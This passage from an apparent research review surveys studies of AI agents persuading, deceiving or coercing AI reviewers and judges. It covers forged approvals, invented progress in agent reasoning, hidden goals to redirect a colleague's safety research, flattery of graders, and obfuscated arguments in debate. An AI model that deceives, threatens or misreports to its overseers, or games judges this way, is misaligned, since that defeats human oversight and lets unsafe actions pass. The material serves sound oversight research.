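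Arguments had much less effect here than in the experiments by Smith and colleagues, probably because the reviewers had so little to decide. A receipt is either on file or missing, so an argument about severity has no bearing on the decision. This fits the earlier finding that models are harder to persuade when the right choice is obvious. Both results may apply only partly to real policies, which mix checks of this kind with words that require interpretation, such as "serious" and "necessary".

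Turning on reasoning reduced the effect of a made-up fact on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not on Seed-2.0-Mini, a small model from ByteDance. Seed also approved 42.1% of the requests that came with a forged approval from a supervisor when reasoning was on, compared with 3.6% when it was off. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest reviewer tested, approved none of the 130 requests under any condition that Yao and colleagues ran on it. Its own judgments had helped to select the requests, which gave it some advantage, but the result still suggests that newer reviewers can handle clear cases well. Nobody has reported the same test on the more debatable cases that Smith and colleagues used.

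### How much repeated asking could explain

Baseline conversations ended after a rejection, but those in the influence arms continued, giving the reviewer up to three more chances to approve. The table shows how many percentage points approvals had risen above the baseline by each of the reviewer's replies.

| Instruction | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Fourth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
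| Persuasion | +1.5 | +9.3 | +15.2 | +19.1 |
| Deception | +5.0 | +15.9 | +24.5 | +31.3 |
| Coercion | +0.7 | +3.2 | +4.8 | +5.8 |

Most of the effect came after the first reply, by which point nearly all the baseline conversations had ended. The effect could therefore come from either better-aimed arguments or extra chances to persuade the reviewer.

If each of four independent decisions had an 8.3% chance of a wrong approval, about 29% of conversations (1 − 0.917⁴) would include at least one. The rate in the persuasion arm was 27%, so on the pooled numbers alone, repetition could account for the whole effect of persuasion. Repetition could not account for the 40% rate in the deception arm, because four chances of 8.3% add up to at most 33%, even if the reviewer never makes more than one error on the same proposal.

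The results for individual reviewers show that persuasion did more than give them extra chances to approve. GPT-5.4 mini approved about 3% of proposals at baseline, so four chances at that rate could produce approvals in at most 12% of conversations, but its approval rate in the persuasion arm was about 27%. Gemma approved none of the data protection proposals at baseline, but persuasion raised its approval rate for them by 23 percentage points on average, and deception raised it by 53.

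The coercion arm of the data protection review is a rough control for the effect of extra chances, since those conversations also continued after a rejection. Approvals did not rise (−0.7 points). Threats might have made reviewers stricter, which could have hidden some benefit from the extra chances. Still, Gemma approved only about 0.2% of the proposals in this arm, so extra chances were not enough to make it approve them.

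Yao and colleagues tested repetition more directly. After a reviewer had denied a request, polite pleas to reconsider and emotional appeals each won approval at most 1.9% of the time in seven combinations of model and reasoning setting. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result for short factual questions. When a model gives in to a user, it responds almost entirely to the answer the user states and hardly at all to the disagreement itself.

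If a reviewer rejected 92% of proposals at first, and each of three further requests had a 1.9% chance of success, repetition would add about 5 percentage points to the approval rate. The conversations in which the persuader ignored its instructions give a similar figure. In the persuasion arm, approvals were about 7 points above baseline when the persuader didn't argue for approval, though there were only 153 such conversations. In the coercion arm, approvals were about 6 points above baseline when the persuader made no threat. Both figures include the effect of anything else the persuader did to win approval, so they probably overstate the effect of repetition.

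Repeated asking therefore probably explains 5 to 7 of the 19 points for persuasion, and a similar amount of the 31 points for deception. The estimate is rough because a reviewer judging severity may be less consistent than one checking for a receipt.

A false claim may also be more believable when it comes in a later turn. When Yao and colleagues sent a made-up fact after a denial, reviewers approved the request 14 to 49 percentage points more often than when the same message came with a fresh copy of the request. In six of the seven combinations, reviewers were also more likely to accept the claim when it came in a separate message after a neutral acknowledgement, with no denial, than when it was part of the original request. This second difference held up in only four of the seven combinations when the researchers repeated the test.

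The gap may have arisen because reviewers took the later message as a sign that the customer's file had changed. When the researchers added a line saying that someone had rechecked the records and found no change, the gap remained statistically significant in only one combination, Seed with reasoning on. So when an agent can reply to a refusal, it gets another attempt, and some reviewers also treat its reply as new evidence.

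### Negotiating a meeting time

Smith and colleagues also studied influence between equals, in two settings. In the first, two assistants arranged a meeting for the people they worked for. Each person's preferred time clashed with something important in the other's calendar, and only one slot was acceptable to both. The persuader scored 1 for its own person's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a slot that clashed with something important in that person's calendar or for no meeting.

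| Instruction to the persuader | Got its preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

At baseline, the assistants nearly always agreed on a compromise. With persuasion, the persuader won its preferred slot far more often, but about as many negotiations failed, so the average score didn't change. The persuader was instructed to hold out for its preferred slot, which helps explain the failures. As the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion conversations, but 62% still ended without a meeting. GPT-5.4 mini gave up the slot 62% of the time.

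The coercion figures are harder to compare with the others because a mistake limited these conversations to eight turns instead of twelve. Every failed coercion negotiation stopped at that limit.

Deception worked best because the targets conceded more often and fewer negotiations broke down. Neither assistant had power over the other, so the advantage of false claims over threats is not limited to cases where the target is a reviewer applying a policy.

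### Redirecting a colleague's research

The second setting between equals used the pairs of research agents mentioned earlier, which shared a forum. The agents worked on ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's imperfect labels, a problem in AI safety research. They did this in a simplified copy of a system that Anthropic had built to automate such work. Each agent was assigned its own research direction. In the influence runs, the persuader also had a hidden goal of getting its colleague to switch from its assigned direction to another.

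The persuader could influence its colleague only through its posts and how it presented its results. A grading model read the colleague's work and scored, from 0 to 1, how far it had moved towards the persuader's chosen direction. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a change of direction.

The hidden goal raised the rate of such changes by 21.4 percentage points across eight persuaders and three targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 62 points when its colleague was a copy of itself and by 59 points when its colleague was GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4, a strong persuader in the review settings, raised it by 0 to 13 points, and o4-mini raised it by at most 7. Twelve of the 23 pairings with a usable estimate showed a statistically significant increase, and none showed a significant decrease.

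Repeated asking can't inflate this result as it does the review results, because no decision ended a run early and baseline runs could last the same 16 working sessions as influence runs. Made-up facts were also rare, so this result is better evidence for the effect of selection and framing than the persuasion arm in the review settings is.

The headline result is weaker evidence that anything went wrong. A researcher who reads a colleague's results and changes direction may be doing the right thing, and the persuader's alternatives were real research ideas, such as using a model's internal activity to find unreliable labels. Smith and colleagues describe the new direction as unproductive, but the result doesn't show that the redirected work was worse. The grader was GPT-4.1 mini, an old, small model, and the human annotators who checked the other settings did not check this one.

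Even so, a company that relies on agents for safety research might not notice this kind of influence. When an agent drifts from one reasonable project to another, the only record is a series of ordinary forum posts. There is no decision to check against a policy later, as there would be after a wrong approval.

### Influence on instruction, and models that may suspect a test

In all five settings, the persuaders tried to influence their targets because the researchers told them to. In the review settings, the researchers told them to do whatever it took to win approval. The results therefore measure what models can do when told to persuade, and provide little evidence about how often an agent would try on its own. The baseline conversations don't provide that evidence either, because the researchers told the persuader not to argue.

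An agent's ability to persuade reviewers matters even if the agent has no inclination to use it. A user might tell the agent to get a change approved by the end of the day, an attacker might take control of it, or its training might have rewarded approvals.

Some models refused such instructions more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to influence the reviewer in 95% of conversations in the coercion arm, 69% in the deception arm and 13% in the persuasion arm. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 26% of conversations in the coercion arm and at most 2% in each of the other two. The other four models refused in at most 4% of conversations in any arm. These rates are upper limits, because the grading model sometimes counted an ordinary statement as a refusal.

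A separate 2026 benchmark, *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* from Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), tests how a model manages a subordinate model that refuses to complete a task. The managing model is not told to use pressure. Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely reported success, unlike other developers' models. This supports the idea that willingness to coerce varies by developer, but the subordinate had no power to approve anything. An agent trying to persuade its own overseer might have more reason to hide what it was doing.

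The models may also have suspected a test. Smith and colleagues gave the agents neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for this. A persuader that recognised the experiment might have refused more often because of its safety training, or tried harder because it knew that nobody would be hurt. A reviewer might have checked the proposal more carefully if it suspected a trap, or less carefully because no real customers would suffer. Suspicion could therefore have raised or lowered the measured effects, and comparing them with the baseline corrects for this only if suspicion was equally common in both conditions. The coercion results may be the most affected, because a persuader that threatens a named colleague over a routine code review makes the scenario look artificial.

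## How persuasive writing shifts the scores of AI judges

In the review experiments, a persuader could read the reviewer's objection, answer it and ask again. Many AI judges instead read a finished piece of work once and score it, so any persuasion must come from the text alone. Developers use these judges to compare models and to supply rewards in training.

### Persuasive language in wrong mathematics

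Mathematics is a clean test of whether persuasive writing sways a judge, because the right score for an answer doesn't depend on its wording. A judge that raises the score because the answer compliments the grader has made a mistake.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran this test on 14 judge models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive language. The seven techniques included flattery, appeals to pity and appeals to the judge's own earlier decisions. Some, such as an invented expert endorsement, are deception rather than persuasion as Smith and colleagues use the terms.

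The paper reports that persuasive writing inflated scores by up to 8%. The 8% rise, from an average of 3.88 to 4.19 on one benchmark, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four judges with full results in the main text. Appeals to consistency with earlier decisions worked best, raising scores in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. They raised scores by an average of 3.2% across all 24, or about a tenth of a point. The paper gives 3.55%, but that average leaves out the two combinations in which the score fell. Appeals to pity and claims of majority support lowered scores on average. GPT-4o gave a lower score in 28 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, so an agent that added rhetoric without knowing its judge could easily have lowered its own score.

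The wrong solutions averaged about 3.5 out of 5 before the researchers added any persuasive language. Some of that score may be fair credit for sound steps, but the judges may also have missed many of the errors.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the rises in approval rates in the review experiments. Suppose a judge passes any solution that scores 4 or more, and persuasive language raises the average score by 0.1. The pass rate would rise by 10 percentage points if one solution in ten went from 3 to 4, but it wouldn't rise if one in ten went from 1 to 2.

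Hwang and colleagues also had one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, choose the better of two solutions to each of 100 questions. The first solution won 36% of the comparisons without persuasive language and between 35.5% and 42% with it, depending on the technique. Most of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties, and the second solution's win rate fell from 41% to no lower than 39%. With only 100 questions, the largest rise, six points, could be partly due to chance.

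Telling the same judge to ignore attempts at persuasion helped little, weakening some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to inflate scores further, because the persuasive language entered the judge's reasoning. The researchers tested these instructions on only one model and one benchmark.

### Ordinary explanations work as well as rhetoric

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the accompanying text. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

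| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled judges as much as an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. Three models, two of which were also judges in the study, rated how rhetorical the arguments were. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the size of the effect. Generic text with no details about the question made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. Specific, plausible support for the answer seems to be what swayed the judges.

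The judges became more lenient with correct answers too. To find out whether they had also become worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to discriminate (d′) from its criterion, or how readily it accepts an answer (c). If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

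d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater willingness to accept. For the averages in the table, adding an ordinary justification moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' calculation for each judge separately gives much the same result, a clear shift towards acceptance with no clear change in discrimination.

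Overall accuracy barely reflects this shift. It fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. If an overseer's main job is to stop harmful actions, approving more safe actions doesn't make up for approving a harmful one, so its developer needs to measure wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

The averages also combine judges that responded differently to explanations. Explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points among the eight open models, all fairly small, and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The rate rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of images, however, explanations made Luna more lenient.

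The questions were hard for these judges, which made the judges easier to sway. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. More reasoning might also help judges resist persuasion. GPT-5.4 got just 59% of the main set right in the judging experiment, even though the researchers had kept only questions it answered correctly with extended thinking, so it was probably reasoning less as a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily swayed weak judges, while strong judges were more selective but could still be misled by high-quality wrong reasoning.

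As in the review experiments, false claims in an agent's account of its own work can mislead a judge more than changes of style do. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites and rewrote the agents' reasoning, leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. Changes of style alone made judges mark 5 to 10 percentage points more of the failed tasks as successes. Invented progress added 20 to 30 points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Unlike the judges in the review experiments, these judges had screenshots that contradicted the false claims.

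In this study, warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Cai and colleagues also had some success telling judges to be conservative, but the results varied widely. The share of wrong answers rejected rose by 22.7 points for one small model and fell by 1 point for another. A developer would have to test such a warning on the judge that will use it.

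### Legal questions with no agreed answer

A judge of a hard legal question has to take arguments seriously, because a good one may be a reason to decide differently, whereas a judge of mathematics should ignore an advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, covering models of different sizes and reasoning settings, read the facts with one argument for each side and chose a winner.

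The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if a judge's verdicts did not depend on who wrote the arguments. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. Chance alone would produce a figure of about 54%, because any departure from 50% counts as persuasion and each pair had about 100 trials. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases, or between 66% and 79% with the largest proprietary judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

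A judge can be unreliable even if the choice of advocate barely affects it. GPT-5 nano, with reasoning set to minimal, was the least affected judge, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. Random verdicts would change about as often, so it seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart. The three large proprietary models changed their verdicts in 11% to 18% of cases, which is still a lot for a change with no legal significance.

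Suttle and Lillis also ran a one-sided test that separates the effect of an argument from the effect of dialogue. They first asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. In one version, the judge read the case and the argument with no record of its first decision. In the other, the argument came as a reply to that decision. The table shows how often the verdict changed, with each model at its higher reasoning setting.

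| Judge | Argument read afresh | Argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its verdict when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier decision, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek were less likely to change their decision when they could see it. A test in which a judge reads an argument once may therefore overstate or understate how easily the same model would be persuaded as a reviewer in conversation. With no argument, the three large models still gave their less common answer in 3% to 8% of trials, so some of the smaller percentages are close to random variation.

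It is unclear whether the AI judges were responding to the better arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them, barely more than the 90 expected from guessing. Both gave GPT-5.1 the highest win rate, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. Legal content probably mattered somewhat, because an advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat an otherwise identical advocate in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

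### Whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones

Judges usually explain their verdicts, and a company might audit a judge by reading its explanations. This only works if the explanations give the real causes of the verdicts. Researchers can test this by changing something that should be irrelevant, such as a label, while leaving the work unchanged. If the verdict changes, the label caused the change, even if the explanation gives other reasons.

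In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, and two people who checked 100 pairs found no clear winner in more than 90 of them. Without labels, the judges chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time. When the first summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the second as the work of older software, they chose the first 75% to 100% of the time.

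The explanations changed as well. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, between 30% and 55% of a judge's explanations used language consistent with the padding, as if the extra length were a merit. An auditor reading such an explanation would see an ordinary reason for the verdict and no sign that padding had influenced it.

The label experiment is harder to interpret because the judges mostly went on choosing the same summary when the researchers swapped the labels. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but not simply because the judges favoured whatever they thought a language model had written. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

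Tapwal and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of the labels by making the judge quote its evidence first, then score each summary using only those quotations, and only then pick a winner. Labels then moved the choices by about one percentage point at most. However, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. A tie was the right answer for these summaries, but a procedure that nearly always declares one will look robust here even if it misses real differences. Having the judge consider a list of criteria before deciding, without first committing to its evidence, increased the effect of the labels.

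Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that judges' stated reasons can omit what influenced their choices. They gave six older judges pairs of answers with made-up dates, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 instead of 1950, but the date never appeared in its stated reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons never included the dates either. Two other models cited the dates in about half of their explanations of factual verdicts, but the dates still shifted their choices by more than 30 points.

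The same doubt applies to the review experiments, where no reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving a proposal.

An auditor could test whether persuasive writing influenced a judge by running it again with the author's commentary removed and the work unchanged, then comparing the two verdicts. If the judge is given two sides, the auditor could reverse their order. Either test needs many cases, because a single verdict may change by chance.

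## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

Most of the reviewers and judges in the experiments so far heard from only one side. In a debate, two models of similar ability argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and each tries to win. The method assumes that both will be as persuasive as they can, and relies on each having a reason to expose the other's false claims.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but the agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments replaced the human judge with a weaker model.

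### How a debate narrows a question

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software review. One debater submits a large code change, and the other, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the submitter defends the result by tracing the function through that input. The critic then disputes a single step, a call to an outside software library. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

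Debate only works if an honest debater can usually defeat a dishonest one. Irving and colleagues state this as a central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides. They left the question to experiments because the answer may differ between kinds of task.

The proof concerns an idealised debate. The judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

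If nobody makes a statement, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. If Alice may make one statement, x, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the search for 300 mutual friends. If Bob may then reply with a statement, y, Alice wins on question q only if

there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (q, x, y).

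The first debater needs a statement that holds up against every reply the second could make. In logical terms, there is a statement that works for every reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every", which extends the range of questions the judge can decide. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs can decide. Debate relies on the opponent to find a lie, while the verifier in an interactive proof catches a lying prover by asking random questions.

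For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 0 and 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
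|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge had to do a few additions and check one number. A debate about the primes up to a trillion would need only about 40 splits.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A simple judge model that saw six random pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the game.

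In the image experiment, neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the theorem assumes that the judge never gets the final check wrong. A language model acting as judge might look up a software library's version, see that one debater was wrong about it, and still accept that debater's excuse. Irving and colleagues also worried that a human judge might favour whichever side matched the judge's existing beliefs.

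### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can find any flaw that exists. To pick the right half in the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, which is an enormous calculation for a large range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. These debates require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a code change, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

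Without such a requirement, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, a false case whose flaw neither side can find quickly. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob, her opponent, can't tell which. He has to guess, so the debate will probably end with the judge checking a range that really contains no factor, and Alice will win even though the number isn't prime.

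The problem also occurs outside number theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in 2020 in experiments where human debaters argued mostly about counterintuitive physics questions.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to solve this problem by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, the judge rules on a simple point. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error was large.

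Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the overall claim is false, because he can be sure that one subclaim is wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level of subclaims, his error falls to about one point. Alice would have to find the flaw herself to win.

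An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the subclaims cause only slight doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. By contrast, an argument with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100 if Alice presents them all at once, because a mistake in any one of them invalidates the argument. A 1% doubt about each step could then leave no confidence in the conclusion.

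Presenting the steps in stages does not avoid this problem. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward from the final round alone can be as high as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in training. The upper bound on the computation Bob needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time.

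The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, including those whose conclusions depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator can still, on average, defeat a false argument that is unstable. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Like the 2018 theorem, the corrected one takes the judge's final ruling as the truth.

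### When only the debaters can see the evidence

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced the comparison. In consultancy, the model usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people are in much the same position when they decide whether to accept a model's answer. The reviewers in the experiments by Smith and colleagues were also in much the same position.

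*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early result. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story. A tool marked the quotations that matched the text, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. The table gives the share of questions the judges got right.

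| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed more than half of the gap. The human judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As persuasiveness increased, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. This is the best evidence that persuasion can help judges reach the correct answer when there is an opponent.

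This result may depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to support it, and the judge would have no way to check. The judges in this experiment lacked information, and debate gave it to them in a form they could trust. An overseer that reads the same code as the agent may not need that help.

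In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and adviser, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question alone. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. When the questions depended on an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better.

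Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers therefore also looked at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges found the adviser about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In the equivalent debates, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. That may be a good trade-off for an overseer whose main job is to stop harmful actions.

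*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an earlier study that fits the same pattern. Debate did not significantly help human judges who had a short time to look at the story themselves.

### When the judge sees everything

More recent work has found some benefit from debate even when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming or logic problem while a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. In the comparison condition, there was no critic and the first model defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it would have rejected.

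The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's score when the researchers added the critic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
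| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, most of the benefit came from judges approving wrong solutions less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of wrong rejections hardly changed.

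Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the study can't show which condition matters more. A debater that solves more problems than the judge is not enough, since the gap in solving ability was about the same for the larger Qwen pair, where debate helped, as for the gpt-oss pair, where it didn't.

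A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one round of debate had worked about as well as three. In theory, debate is powerful because long exchanges narrow the disagreement to one point, but experiments with untrained debaters have so far mostly supported the simpler method of asking a second model for criticism.

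*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates on little-known topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each judge chose between two statements before the debate and again afterwards.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
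| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. The researchers made sure that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. If those people had merely become unsure and guessed, their accuracy would have risen towards 50%, and 57.6% is not far above that. Accuracy barely changed in the consultancy group, which started at 51%.

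Gemma's result is more worrying. After reading a strong model's case for each side, Gemma did no better than chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly on its own. When the sides disagree, at least one is making a skilled argument for a wrong answer, so a judge that can't tell which argument is right does better without the debate.

The study also tested how existing beliefs affect judges. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These judges may have been following their instructions more than defending a belief, so the results are weak evidence of how firmly a model would hold to its own mistaken belief.

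### Whether lying is a handicap

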